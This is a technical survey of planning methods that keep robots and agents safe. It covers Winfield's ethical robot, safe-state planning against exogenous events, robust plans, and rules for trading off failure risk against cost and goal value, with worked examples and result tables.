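### The robot that changed its mind

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when someone else is in danger. Suppose a person is walking towards a hole, and a robot can either stand still or drive past. The person falls in either way, so driving past does no harm compared with doing nothing. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that treats standing still as one option among several and predicts how each option would affect the robot and others.

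A component called the consequence engine simulates each possible next action before the robot takes it. It then rates the outcome for everyone involved, with 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with four actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
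| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest danger to the human. Here it goes right and bumps into the human, which keeps the human from reaching the hole. Weld and Etzioni had left harm through inaction as an open problem, and this rule covers it for one kind of accident.

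In the experiments, small wheeled robots played all the parts, and the hole was an area defined in software. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each to a point on a grid, up to 10 seconds ahead. The robot scored each move by how close it came to the goal, but gave more weight to getting close to any other robot that was in danger in the simulation.

The rescuer robot always avoided the hole when it was alone, and it intervened successfully in every run when one other robot was heading for the hole. Winfield and colleagues then added a second robot in danger, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) points out in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* that there was enough time to save one. The videos showed that the rescuer sometimes set off towards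 one robot, detected the other, turned round and reached neither.

The robot hesitated because the two rescues had almost equal scores, the engine recalculated them twice a second, and the controller kept no memory of what the robot was already doing. A tiny shift in position could therefore reverse the choice. Most of the successes were due to noise, when the simulation happened to show one robot in danger slightly before the other. Winfield and his colleagues deliberately left out a rule for whom to save, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. But the robot could have avoided the worst result without an ethical theory by keeping to its first choice unless another became better by a clear margin.

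*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) later replaced the engine's weighted scores with a strict order of priority. The engine first keeps only the actions least harmful to humans, then, among those, the actions least harmful to the robot. The robot picks the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal. This change made it possible to check the program in a simulated world of five by five squares using a model checker, a tool that examines every possible run.

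The tool confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't confirm that no human ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. It did confirm that a human never fell in if the robot knew of the danger and had a safe path to that human. This result was partly due to the layout. Whenever both humans were in danger at once, the hole blocked the way to one of them, so the simulated robot never had to choose between them, as the real robot had when it hesitated.

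Vanderelst and Winfield moved the engine to humanoid Nao robots. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this version simulates a sample of the possible actions instead of all of them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes it as also running less often, every few seconds. If the engine predicts harm, it interrupts the robot's plan and sets new goals. If the world changes while the robot is pursuing these goals, the engine may set newer ones that take priority, so such a robot could still turn back halfway to a rescue.

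## Planning between safe states

An agent can respect a danger threshold at every step and still die partway across three platforms, because the threshold does not depend on whether the agent can finish the crossing. In 2020, Chrpa and colleagues proposed a method that replaces the numerical threshold with the label "safe". A state is safe if events alone can never turn it into a dead end. The agent leaves a safe state only if it has a sequence of actions that will bring it to another safe state whatever happens on the way.

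### Robust plans and how to check them

A *robust plan* is an action sequence that the agent can carry out and that reaches its goal whatever events occur. In symbols, π is robust from the initial state I if the goal G is true in every state in δ(I, π). A sequence is *safely applicable* in a state if, whatever events occur, the agent can carry it out from there and always ends in a safe state. The states in between may be dangerous to any degree.

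Checking this directly would mean listing every state that events could produce. Chrpa and colleagues instead keep track of individual facts, as in the lower bound on the danger count. Let sᵢ be the state after the i-th action if no event ever occurs. Alongside it, the planner keeps two sets of atoms: p⁺, the atoms that events may have added by now, and p⁻, the atoms that events may have deleted. Both are empty at the start. For each action in the sequence, the planner does the following:

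1. It checks the action's preconditions. If any of them is in p⁻, events may have made the action impossible, and the planner rejects the sequence.
2. It applies the action. Atoms that the action deletes leave p⁺, and atoms that it adds leave p⁻, because the action has settled whether they are true.
3. It finds every event whose preconditions are all in sᵢ or p⁺. It puts the atoms these events add into p⁺ and the atoms they delete into p⁻.

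After the last action, every goal atom must be in the final state sₙ and not in p⁻. The procedure may overestimate what events can do and underestimate what the agent can do, so any sequence that passes is robust. A sequence that fails may still be robust, because the procedure can allow events that could never happen together, as with the two airlock doors.

Suppose both platforms in the four-place crossing are large. The three moves give these sets:

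| The agent has moved to | p⁺ (for both platforms) | p⁻ (for both platforms) | What the agent needs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | medium | large | at(p1), present(p2) |
| Platform 2 | medium, small | large, medium | at(p2), present(right) |
| Right bank | medium, small, gone | large, medium, small, present | at(right), the goal |

Nothing in the last column is in p⁻ at that point, so the plan is robust. The agent is on the bank by the time a platform could vanish.

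With three large platforms, the sets are the same for the first two moves, except that they also cover platform 3. When the agent reaches platform 3, small(p3) is in p⁺ and at(p3) is true, so the platform may vanish under the agent. That would delete at(p3), which the final move requires, so the planner rejects the plan. Large is the best condition a platform can be in, so no fixed sequence of moves is certain to get the agent across three platforms.

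The first of two platforms may be medium, because the agent leaves it after one turn. The second must be large, because it has already had a turn to shrink when the agent steps onto it.

The planner has to find robust plans as well as check them. Chrpa and colleagues encode what is certainly true and what is possibly true in the planning problem itself, so that an ordinary classical planner can do the search. Every atom that matters to both the agent and the events gets a twin. Actions depend on the original, which means "certainly true", and events depend on the twin, which means "possibly true". Events can delete only originals and add only twins. After each of the agent's actions, the planner has to insert a special action that applies all the possible events at once, so one successor state replaces the 2ⁿ results of n independent events.

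### Credits for unsafe actions

The set of things that may have changed grows with every turn, so robust plans usually exist only over short distances. An agent with a distant goal needs a route on which safe states are close together.

An action is *safe* in this method if it always leads to a safe state, and *unsafe* otherwise. For example, moving onto a solid platform is safe, but moving onto a shrinking one is unsafe. Before it sets off, the agent makes a *reference plan*, which ignores events but contains at most d unsafe actions in a row. To enforce the limit, Chrpa and colleagues give the agent d credits. Each unsafe action uses one credit, and the agent cannot take one without a credit left. Each safe action restores all d credits.

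With one credit, the agent in the two-platform crossing can step onto platform 1 but then can only go back. With two credits, it can cross both platforms, and it gets its credits back when it steps onto the right bank. The credits are ordinary atoms in the model, so this approach also works with an unmodified classical planner.

### The execution loop

The whole method works as follows:

1. The agent looks for a robust plan that goes all the way to the goal. If it finds one, it carries it out and is done.
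2. Otherwise it looks for a reference plan with a limit of one unsafe action in a row, then two, and so on. If it finds none before the limit reaches a preset maximum, it gives up.
3. It takes the longest safely applicable sequence at the start of the reference plan and carries it out.
4. If there is no such sequence, it looks for a robust detour to the next safe state on its route. If there is no detour either, it applies noop.
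5. It observes the new state and returns to step 3 with the rest of the plan, until it reaches the goal.

The detour only has to supply the facts that the rest of the plan or the goal needs from the skipped actions, so it can end in a state that differs from the next safe state.

When platform 1 was medium and platform 2 small, the replanning agent walked to its death without warning. The safe-state agent finds no safely applicable sequence in that state, so it waits on the left bank until the platforms are in a suitable condition.

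In the simplest ship problem, the underwater vehicle's reference plan crosses a ship's path in two places. At the first, the ship needs eight steps to interfere and the vehicle needs only five to get across, so the vehicle goes ahead. At the second, the ship would have time to arrive, so the vehicle stops in a safe cell, observes where the ship is, and finds a detour that passes behind it. The detour is robust because the ship only moves forwards.

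### What the method guarantees

If the agent starts in a safe state, it is in a safe state every time it stops to observe. It also never enters a dead end between observations, because it could not be certain of reaching safety if it did.

This works only if the model includes every event that can occur and the agent and the environment take turns. The agent's actions must do what the model predicts, and the agent must observe the state correctly before each stretch. Somebody must also give the planner a formula that identifies the safe states, and that formula must not cover any unsafe state.

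The agent is not guaranteed to reach its goal, because doing so may take luck, which the agent doesn't rely on. But the goal always remains possible, because a safe state is not a dead end.

### Results on twelve problems

Chrpa and colleagues compared the safe-state agent with the two replanning agents and with the danger-count agent that reacts to a dang below 2. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the six ship and six platform problems, and all four agents planned with LAMA. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

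| Problem | Replans when stuck | Replans after every event | Danger count | Safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships 1 | 76 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Ships 2 | 49 | 57 | 98 | 100 |
| Ships 3 | 50 | 47 | 80 | 100 |
| Ships 4 | 98 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Ships 5 | 85 | 67 | 98 | 100 |
| Ships 6 | 83 | 61 | 97 | 100 |
| Platforms 1 | 24 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Platforms 2 | 18 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Platforms 3 | 14 | 13 | 95 | 100 |
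| Platforms 4 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Platforms 5 | 3 | 1 | 83 | 100 |
| Platforms 6 | 19 | 8 | 95 | 100 |

The safe-state agent survived all 1,200 runs, as guaranteed if the program is correct. It also finished every mission, which is more informative because the guarantee doesn't cover it. However, the problems suited the agent because the safe states were close enough together that it never needed more than three unsafe actions in a row.

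The next table gives the lowest and highest averages over the six problems of each kind. Action counts include noops and come only from successful runs.

| Agent | Ships: actions | Ships: planning time | Platforms: actions | Platforms: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replans when stuck | 37–76 | 0.2–0.9 s | 22–43 | 0.4–1.3 s |
| Replans after every event | 36–110 | 3.3–43.6 s | 15–46 | 2.7–6.3 s |
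| Danger count | 42–79 | 1.4–2.9 s | 61–153 | 6.5–21.5 s |
| Safe states | 33–77 | 0.4–7.0 s | 16–58 | 0.6–2.2 s |

The replanning agents look efficient on the platforms because they hurry across and the results include only the runs they survive. On the two problems with three ships in adjacent columns, the safe-state agent needed more planning time than the danger-count agent, with 2.2 seconds against 1.6 on the small grid and 7.0 against 2.7 on the large one. It took longer because it tried limits of one and two without success before it found a reference plan with a limit of three.

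On the first ship problem, the only one of the twelve that PRP solved, the safe-state agent planned for 0.4 seconds and PRP for 987 seconds. The agent saves time by planning only for the situations it meets, whereas PRP works out a complete policy in advance.

On the first five platform problems, the danger-count agent used 2.1 to 2.6 times as many actions as the safe-state agent. Chrpa and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which lets the danger-count agent step onto a large platform but not a medium one. The safe-state agent can use a medium platform if there is solid ground on the other side, because the platform cannot vanish before the agent steps off it. If each platform has the same chance of changing every turn, the safe-state agent waits on average half as long for a usable platform, which roughly fits the results. Whenever the danger-count agent abandons a plan, it also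 makes two new ones, first to a safe state and then to the goal, which adds to its planning time.

The sixth platform problem shows an even larger gap, 112 actions against 16, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with its description. It is described as a nine-by-nine version of a problem with a resource on every solid platform. That would mean 41 such platforms, each two moves from the next, so no agent could visit them all in 16 actions. Either the 16 is a misprint or the problem contained far fewer resources.

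### When no robust plan exists

At the crossing with three platforms, the safe-state agent waits on the left bank forever, because the platforms never reach a suitable state and the agent's loop has no stopping rule.

Yet a policy exists that gets the agent across without any risk. The agent steps onto platform 1 when it is large or medium. If platform 2 is then large or medium and platform 3 is large, the agent crosses. Otherwise it waits on platform 1, and if that platform becomes small, it steps back to the bank and starts again. Under the fairness assumption, it eventually gets across. This works because the agent observes the platforms again after its first step, while it can still retreat. With a robust plan, it has to commit to all four moves before making the first one.

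Chrpa and colleagues point out that the replanning and danger-count agents might also sometimes get across, because they take chances. In a world full of such crossings, they would complete more missions than the safe-state agent but lose more robots. A stuck robot is better in practice than a destroyed one, since the team can recover a vehicle that no ship has hit. If safe states are sparse, Chrpa and colleagues suggest using Markov decision processes or Monte Carlo tree search, so that the agent can at least maximise its chance of success.

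### Waiting for events that recur

Sometimes an agent lacks a robust plan to the next safe state but would have had one on a different route. Suppose an underwater vehicle has to get from the left column of a three-by-three grid to the right column, and a ship patrols the middle column. If the vehicle crosses in the middle row, the ship is always in the cell it must cross or next to that cell, so waiting never helps. If it crosses in the bottom row, it only has to wait until the ship is in the top row. Each route contains one unsafe action, so the limit on unsafe actions cannot distinguish the good route from the bad one.

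In their 2021 work on recurring events, Chrpa and colleagues check this before the agent sets off. They call an event reversible in a state if later events can restore that state. A ship's movement is reversible if the ship can come back, and an empty platform's disappearance is reversible because the platform will reappear. If only reversible events can occur while the agent stays out of the way, events can always restore the present state, so the agent is safe where it is unless it was already in a dead end. Any arrangement of ships or platforms that events can produce now also remains possible later, and under the fairness assumption the right arrangement will eventually occur.

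The planner therefore has to show only that, for each unsafe stretch of the route, events can produce some arrangement that makes the stretch robust. A stretch is robust if, even in the worst case, no event can block an action before the agent gets to it and no fatal event can occur before the agent has taken the action that ends the danger. In the resulting *eventually applicable* plan, the agent follows a fixed route and waits before each dangerous stretch until it is certain to cross safely.

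Chrpa and colleagues compared this method with the 2020 method on eight ship tasks and eight platform tasks, running each plan ten times for up to 1,000 steps. The new method solved all 16. The 2020 method solved five, got stuck on eight and found no reference plan within ten minutes on three. In the platform tasks, the 2020 method often chose routes over platforms with only one size, which may vanish as soon as the agent steps onto them.

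The comparison favours the new method in two ways. Chrpa and colleagues included only tasks for which an eventually applicable plan exists. They also had the agents wait whenever the next stretch was not safely applicable. Under the 2020 method, the agents would have looked for a detour, and some of those that got stuck might have found one.

The agent can spend most of the mission waiting. With three ships cruising through a five-by-five grid, a plan of 29 actions took 136 steps on average, because the vehicle had to cross all their corridors in stretches of five actions. The method also doesn't help with three ordinary platforms in a row, since the agent still commits to a fixed sequence before each stretch.

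### When events don't take turns

All these guarantees depend on the agent and the environment taking turns, with each platform shrinking by at most one size per turn. Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, drop this assumption and allow any finite sequence of events between two of the agent's actions, because a real action may take long enough for many things to happen. A robust plan has to withstand all such sequences.

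This definition is much harder to satisfy. A large platform may shrink to medium, then to small, and vanish before the agent takes its next step, so no robust plan crosses even one platform. The danger count also loses most of its meaning, because every dangerous state that isn't yet a dead end gets a count of 1. In the ship problems, a robust plan must stay out of the ships' corridors or, if the vehicle can dive, pass beneath them. In another test domain, a service robot carries items between rooms, and a fragile item may crack whenever both of the robot's hands are full. The robust plan is to carry fragile items one at a time.

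To test a plan, Chrpa and Karpas use a classical planner to search for events that, inserted between the plan's actions, make one of the actions or the goal impossible. If the planner proves that no such events exist, the plan is robust. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so they also give a fast check that ignores what events delete. This check rejects some robust plans. For example, a ship may have only enough fuel for two moves, but because the check ignores fuel use, it treats the ship as able to go anywhere.

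In tests, the two methods gave the same answer for all 18 plans, each within 0.3 seconds. LAMA had made these plans without considering events, and only eight were robust. A planner with the fast check built in found robust plans for all 18 problems, though it needed more than 14 minutes for each of the two largest.

An agent that follows such a plan doesn't have to observe anything or choose when to act. Chrpa and Karpas let it do both in *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2024). The order of the actions is still fixed, but the agent waits for a condition before each one. For example, the vehicle enters a ship's corridor only after the ship has left the area for good. A classical planner first makes a plan that can use events as if they were the agent's own actions. The program then removes the events and works backwards from the goal, checking that each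 action will eventually become possible whatever nature does.

Whether waiting helps depends on the assumption about turns. Chrpa and Karpas tested a variant in which ships move up and down their columns and never leave. No strategy with a fixed order of actions works in this variant, because a ship anywhere in the column may reach the vehicle before the vehicle acts again. With strict turns, the vehicle on the three-by-three grid could cross in front of such a ship.

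They also describe a task that the agent cannot solve by waiting, even if nothing threatens it. A ship drops an object in a random place, and the vehicle has to collect it. A policy can direct the vehicle to wherever the object lands, but a fixed sequence of actions cannot, because it is chosen before the object is dropped.

Later papers continue both lines of work. *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2025) uses robust plans as the basis for generating strategies that wait. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) returns to plans that work even against a hostile nature, which Chrpa and Karpas argue people can understand more easily than policies. The project's page at CIIRC, a research institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague, describes a simulator called PANSim, in which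 users can follow an agent's behaviour step by step.

### Keeping a route to safety under time pressure

Chrpa and colleagues took the idea of planning with safe states from work on real-time search, where the agent must choose its next action within a fixed time and cannot search all the way to the goal. The danger there comes from the agent acting before it has searched far enough ahead. For example, a car on a racetrack may accelerate along the route that looks best and then be unable to stop before the wall.

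SafeRTS, a search method from 2018, addresses this by proving that a state is safe before the agent commits to moving towards it. A proof is a route from that state to one already known to be safe, such as one where the car has stopped. For SafeRTS, safety depends on what the agent can do, while in the work on events it depends on what the environment can do if the agent stays passive. A car heading for a wall with room to brake is safe by the SafeRTS definition, but unsafe by the other if the modeller represents the car's rolling as an event.

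Proving states safe uses search time that the agent could spend on finding the goal. Cserna, Gall and Ruml found in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* that exploring the surroundings first and then deciding which states are worth proving safe is more efficient. Remembering dead ends from failed proofs helped a little more. They also measured how hard the proofs are in a simulated airspace with obstacles. At an altitude of 3, a state was safe with a probability of 0.95 and the proof was 4 steps long. At an altitude of 19, the probability was 0.06 and the proof was 32 steps long, so an agent that requires a proof will tend to stay at low altitudes.

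### Requiring every outcome to be safe

A simpler rule is to allow an action only if every state it may lead to is safe. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, added this rule to a planner called Tumato. Each action has one intended effect and a list of things that may happen instead. When the planner works towards the goal, it counts only on the intended effect. When it checks safety, it considers all of them:

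action a is allowed in state s ⇔ every possible effect of a in s satisfies the safety conditions

In their example, a factory robot has a conveyor belt on its back, and the belt must be off whenever the robot is in a corridor or at its charger. With the new rule, the user states this condition once. Previously, the user had to identify every combination of state and action that could break it, and update the list whenever the robot gained a new action.

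The rule covers only the next action, but the planner must find an allowed action for every state the robot may be in. If it succeeds, a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe unless something happens that the user did not list. If any state has no allowed action, the planner returns no policy and reports that state to the user. In the platform example, an agent would have no allowed action on a small middle platform with both neighbours gone. The user would have to rule out that state by assumption or change the problem. The planner also solves a separate problem for each state. It took 75 seconds for a model with 2,688 states, while the shrinking platforms in the five-by-five grid alone have more than 16 million possible arrangements.

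The rule fails when the robot starts in danger and needs more than one action to get out. Suppose the two outermost rings of cells in a grid are unsafe, and someone pushes a robot into the outer one. Every move towards the centre ends in another unsafe cell, so the planner allows none. Vermaelen and Holvoet acknowledge that the planner can restore safety only in a single step, and they leave longer escapes to future work. A safely applicable sequence doesn't have this restriction, because only its final state has to be safe. For example, an agent on the middle of three large platforms can reach a bank in two moves whatever the platforms do, even though the first move takes it to another shrinking platform.

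## Weighing the goal against the danger

At the crossing with three platforms, the safe-state agent waits forever, although an agent that accepted some risk would often get across. Whether it should go depends on how likely it is to die on the way, how much effort the crossing takes and how much the goal is worth. The planner needs a rule for weighing these three factors.

### Three options and five rules

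Suppose an underwater vehicle has to collect a sample. Plan A goes straight across a shipping lane, and plan B takes a longer way round. The vehicle can also stay in the harbour, which uses no energy and is perfectly safe, but then it never collects the sample. Let F(π) be the failure probability of plan π, here the chance of losing the vehicle. P(π) is the chance of reaching the goal, and C(π) is the energy the plan uses, which counts even if a ship hits the vehicle.

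| Option | F | P | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.05 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Plan B | 0.01 | 0.99 | 20 |
| Stay in the harbour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five common rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No danger at all | Require F(π) = 0, then maximise P(π) | Harbour |
| Limit on failure | Require P(π) ≥ 1 − ε, then minimise C(π) | A if ε is 0.05 or more, B if it is at least 0.01 but below 0.05, otherwise nothing |
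| Penalty for failure | Minimise C(π) + D · (1 − P(π)) | Depends on the penalty D |
| Safety first, goal as tie-breaker | Minimise F(π), then maximise P(π) | Harbour |
| Goal probability first, cost as tie-breaker | Maximise P(π), then minimise C(π) | B |

Forbidding all danger and putting safety first both keep the agent in the harbour, however valuable the sample is, because every plan that leaves has some probability of failure. The two rules differ only when every option is dangerous. For example, if an agent is on a small platform between two other small ones, forbidding all danger leaves it with no permitted action, whereas putting safety first selects the least dangerous action.

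Putting goal probability first goes too far the other way. The vehicle takes plan B, and would do so even if B's cost were 20,000 instead of 20, because cost only breaks exact ties.

The limit in the table applies to the chance of missing the goal for any reason, so it rules out staying in the harbour. If the limit applied only to F, a planner looking for the lowest-cost plan would keep the vehicle in the harbour however high the limit was, because no plan would score lower than doing nothing.

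### Putting a price on failure

With a penalty of D for failure, plan A has an expected cost of 10 + 0.05D, plan B has one of 20 + 0.01D, and staying in the harbour has one of D. Staying is best if D is below about 10.5, plan A is best from there up to 250, and plan B is best above 250. The modeller therefore only needs to know which of these three ranges D falls in.

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) worked out what such a penalty means for a planner. In their example, someone with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. The scheduled flight is the rational choice because missing the concert loses no more than the price of the ticket.

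The obvious method is to charge D whenever the agent enters a dead end, but this can make a hopeful state look worse than a hopeless one. Suppose D is 100, and a state offers only one action, which costs 1.01, reaches the goal with a chance of 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 · 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the cost of the dead end itself. Raising D doesn't help, because one can construct such a state for any D. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up anywhere for the price D:

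J(s) = min { D, min over actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ] }

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, and it is 0 at the goal. J(s) is now at most D in every state. A planner can solve this equation with standard methods because giving up works like an extra action that leads to the goal with cost D.

With a single penalty, a vehicle in the harbour counts as just as bad an outcome as a vehicle at the bottom of the sea. The modeller can avoid this by setting separate penalties for losing the vehicle and abandoning the mission. If these are 1,000 and 25, the expected penalty is 60 for plan A, 30 for plan B and 25 for staying in the harbour, so the vehicle should stay. If the penalty for abandoning the mission is 50, it should take plan B. Giving up also has to be physically possible, since an agent that gives up halfway across the shrinking platforms still dies.

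Moderate penalties can hide large differences in risk. In another example by Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the penalty rule rates them equally even though only the first is certain to succeed.

### When failure has no price

Some failures seem too bad for any finite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbers planning an ascent of Mount Everest, who may regard their lives as infinitely valuable. Every route carries some risk of death, so an infinite penalty for dying makes the expected cost of every route infinite, and expected cost can no longer guide the choice. Kolobov and colleagues suggest maximising the chance of reaching the goal and using cost only to decide between plans with the same chance.

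A planner can do this in two stages. It first computes P*(s), the highest chance of reaching the goal from each state, and discards every action that doesn't achieve it. Among the remaining actions it minimises the cost of successful runs. To do so, it replaces each transition probability with the probability of that transition given that the agent eventually succeeds:

P(s′ | s, a) · P*(s′) / P*(s)

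Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a state where success is certain or to one where the chance of success is 0.5. The overall chance of success is 0.75, and two thirds of the successful runs pass through the first state. The planner therefore weights the costs for the two states by 2/3 and 1/3, and leaves out the cost of runs that fail.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that any finite penalty above some threshold gives the same optimal policies as an infinite one. For the underwater vehicle, the threshold is 250. They know of no principled way to find it in advance but consider it easy to guess in practice. In their tests on 21 problems from planning competitions, a penalty of 500 always produced a policy that was optimal by both criteria, and solving with the finite penalty was at least ten times as fast. These results are a good practical argument for a large finite penalty, though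 a guess that works on competition problems may be too low for a problem in which staying safe takes more effort.

### What a small gain in safety is worth

In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) object to the rule of putting goal probability first. They imagine a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can swim, and the risk of reaching the waterfall is lower the farther upstream they enter the water. There is a bridge ten kilometres upstream. The rule always sends the person to the bridge, even if swimming across from a few kilometres upstream would be almost as safe. They prove that a planner using this rule may accept an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of success.

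Their alternative comes from expected utility theory. Each plan is treated as a lottery over possible histories, and each history gets a utility:

utility = u(total cost) + K if the history reaches the goal, and u(total cost) otherwise

The function u decreases as cost rises but stays between a minimum U_min and a maximum U_max. The constant K is the value of reaching the goal. If K is greater than U_max − U_min, any history that reaches the goal is better than any that doesn't, whatever their costs. But because the planner chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, it may accept a slightly lower chance of success if that greatly reduces the cost.

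The argument for using expected utility rests on axioms about rational preference, and one of them, continuity, conflicts with putting goal probability first. Reaching the goal with few resources is better than reaching it with many, which is better than failing. By continuity, some gamble between reaching the goal with few resources and failing must be as good as certainly reaching it with many. If goal probability always comes first, no gamble with any chance of failure is that good. A climber who regards death as infinitely bad can reject continuity, but presumably accepts a tiny risk of death by driving to the mountain.

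With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the function Freire and Delgado used in their tests, the underwater vehicle should stay in the harbour if K is below about 0.67, follow plan A if K is between 0.67 and 5.8, and follow plan B if K is higher. Because u never falls below 0, plan B beats plan A however much B costs once K is above 9.2, which is the behaviour Freire and Delgado criticise. They present a related property as an advantage, because the modeller can choose K to protect a given difference in goal probability without knowing the costs.

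It is also debatable whether an agent should always prefer success to failure. With K above U_max − U_min, the agent would accept any cost to collect the sample for certain rather than stay in the harbour at no cost. Under the rule of Kolobov and colleagues, the agent gives up once the expected cost reaches D. Their rule seems more sensible for a sample, and goals that justify any cost are probably rare.

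In the tests, an agent crossed a river five cells wide with a bridge 100 cells up the bank. Crossing by the bridge took 201 moves and always succeeded. Freire and Delgado varied the chance that the current would carry the swimmer downstream at each step. With K = 1, the chance of success was above 0.96 in every case. Penalties and discounting, which gives later costs less weight, produced similar trade-offs to GUBS in the two weaker currents. In the strongest current, GUBS had a lower chance of success than these methods for the same cost. Freire and Delgado attributed this to a risk-averse utility function, but by the usual definition their function is risk-seeking about cost.

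### Attitudes to risk

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a certain result to a gamble with the same average result, and risk-seeking if it prefers the gamble. In *Utility-Based Planning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) point out that either attitude can be reasonable. For example, a robot racing to find a coffee pot should take chances if only first place counts and its rivals may be slightly faster.

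A planner cannot replace each action's cost with its utility and add up the results, because the utility of a total cost is usually not the sum of the separate utilities. The best action may also depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. In an example from Koenig and Simmons, the utility of a total cost C is −√C, and the agent must choose between a certain cost of 0.48 and a gamble that costs 0.10 or 1.00 with equal probability.

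| Already spent | Utility of the certain cost | Utility of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | Gamble |
| 1.00 | −1.217 | −1.232 | Certain cost |

The planner therefore has to treat the same place as a different state for each total cost the agent may have accumulated. GUBS also has this drawback, and its algorithm keeps a separate value for each combination of state and total cost.

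Exponential utility functions avoid the problem. Adding the same amount to every possible cost multiplies every utility by the same factor, so past spending doesn't change the order of the options. For a risk-seeking agent, the utility of a total cost C is γ^(−C) with γ above 1, and the value of a state is

U(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · γ^(−c) · U(s′)

where c is the cost of the step and U is 1 at the goal. Each factor γ^(−c) is below 1, so the weighted probabilities add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing part as the chance of falling into an imaginary dead end. Maximising utility is then the same as maximising the chance of reaching the goal in this altered problem, which means that an ordinary planner for goal probability can do it.

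The cost of losing the vehicle at which the agent should switch plans depends on its attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent switches from plan A to plan B when that cost reaches 250. A risk-averse agent that minimises the average of 1.01^C switches at about 131. A risk-seeking agent that maximises the average of 1.01^(−C) never switches, because its utility cannot fall below 0 however large the loss. Risk-seeking exponential utility is therefore unsuitable for an agent that should treat some losses as catastrophic.

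As γ increases, the risk-seeking agent judges each plan more and more by its luckiest result, as if events were trying to help.

### Setting a limit

All these methods need somebody to say how bad failure is compared with cost. In the 1994 paper *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, Goldman and Boddy (2013) instead have the user choose a limit, ε, on the probability of failure, and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They took the idea from engineers of risky systems, who often specify a maximum acceptable failure rate for a period of use when a utility model is infeasible or undesirable.

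A limit can also make planning easier. Goldman and Boddy use conditional plans, which branch wherever an action or observation can have several outcomes. For example, a skier drives towards one resort and, if the road is closed, tries another. The planner multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds the results for the branches that reach the goal. It works on the most probable unfinished branch first and can stop once the total reaches 1 − ε, so it doesn't have to plan for the least likely situations.

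The multiplication assumes that the outcomes are independent. Goldman and Boddy give an example in which they are not. A blizzard has a probability of 0.1. Each road is clear with a probability of 0.1 during a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so each is closed about 9 per cent of the time. A planner that assumed independence would calculate that both roads are closed 0.8 per cent of the time, and would accept the two-road plan if the limit on the probability of failure were 1 per cent. But one blizzard can close both roads, so the plan fails 8.1 per cent of the time. Goldman and Boddy's more elaborate planner builds both the plan and a model of common causes, such as the weather.

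With a limit, a tiny change in ε can also reverse the agent's choice. With ε = 0.05, the underwater vehicle chooses plan A, which is five times as risky as plan B, even if it saves only one unit of energy, but with ε = 0.049 it rejects plan A however much energy it would save. A limit therefore suits cases where there is a good reason for the particular number, such as a legal requirement.

### Guarding against failure before seeking the goal

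CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, builds the priority of safety into the search for a plan. Atkins, Durfee and Shin (2013), in *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models*, a paper from 1996, apply it to automatic flight. The planner starts from the possible initial states and works outwards:

1. It lists the states that events and its chosen actions can produce.
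2. If an event could turn a state into a failure, it chooses an action that will prevent this and gives the action a deadline.
3. If no such event threatens the state, it may choose an action that brings the aircraft closer to the goal.
4. It stops when it has guarded against every reachable failure and found at least one path to the goal.

The plan must prevent failure on every path but, by design, needs to reach the goal on only one. The aircraft may therefore reach a safe state from which the plan offers no way to the goal. Atkins and colleagues call this a dead end, although it isn't one in the stricter sense, because a new plan may still succeed. Requiring one path to the goal prevents the inaction that the simple safety-first rule leads to, because a planner that found only the harbour option would go back and try other actions.

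A separate program then schedules all the tests and actions so that the aircraft's processor can meet every deadline. If it can't find such a schedule, the planner tries other actions. Atkins and colleagues added probabilities so that the planner can also drop the least likely states, such as the aircraft flying into a tornado. If one of these occurs, the system detects it and makes a new plan.

Ignoring unlikely states is reasonable when computing time is limited, but it weakens the guarantee. If the planner ignored states with a probability below 0.02, it would treat plan B as free of danger. The ignored emergencies may also be the ones that leave the aircraft the least time to make a new plan.

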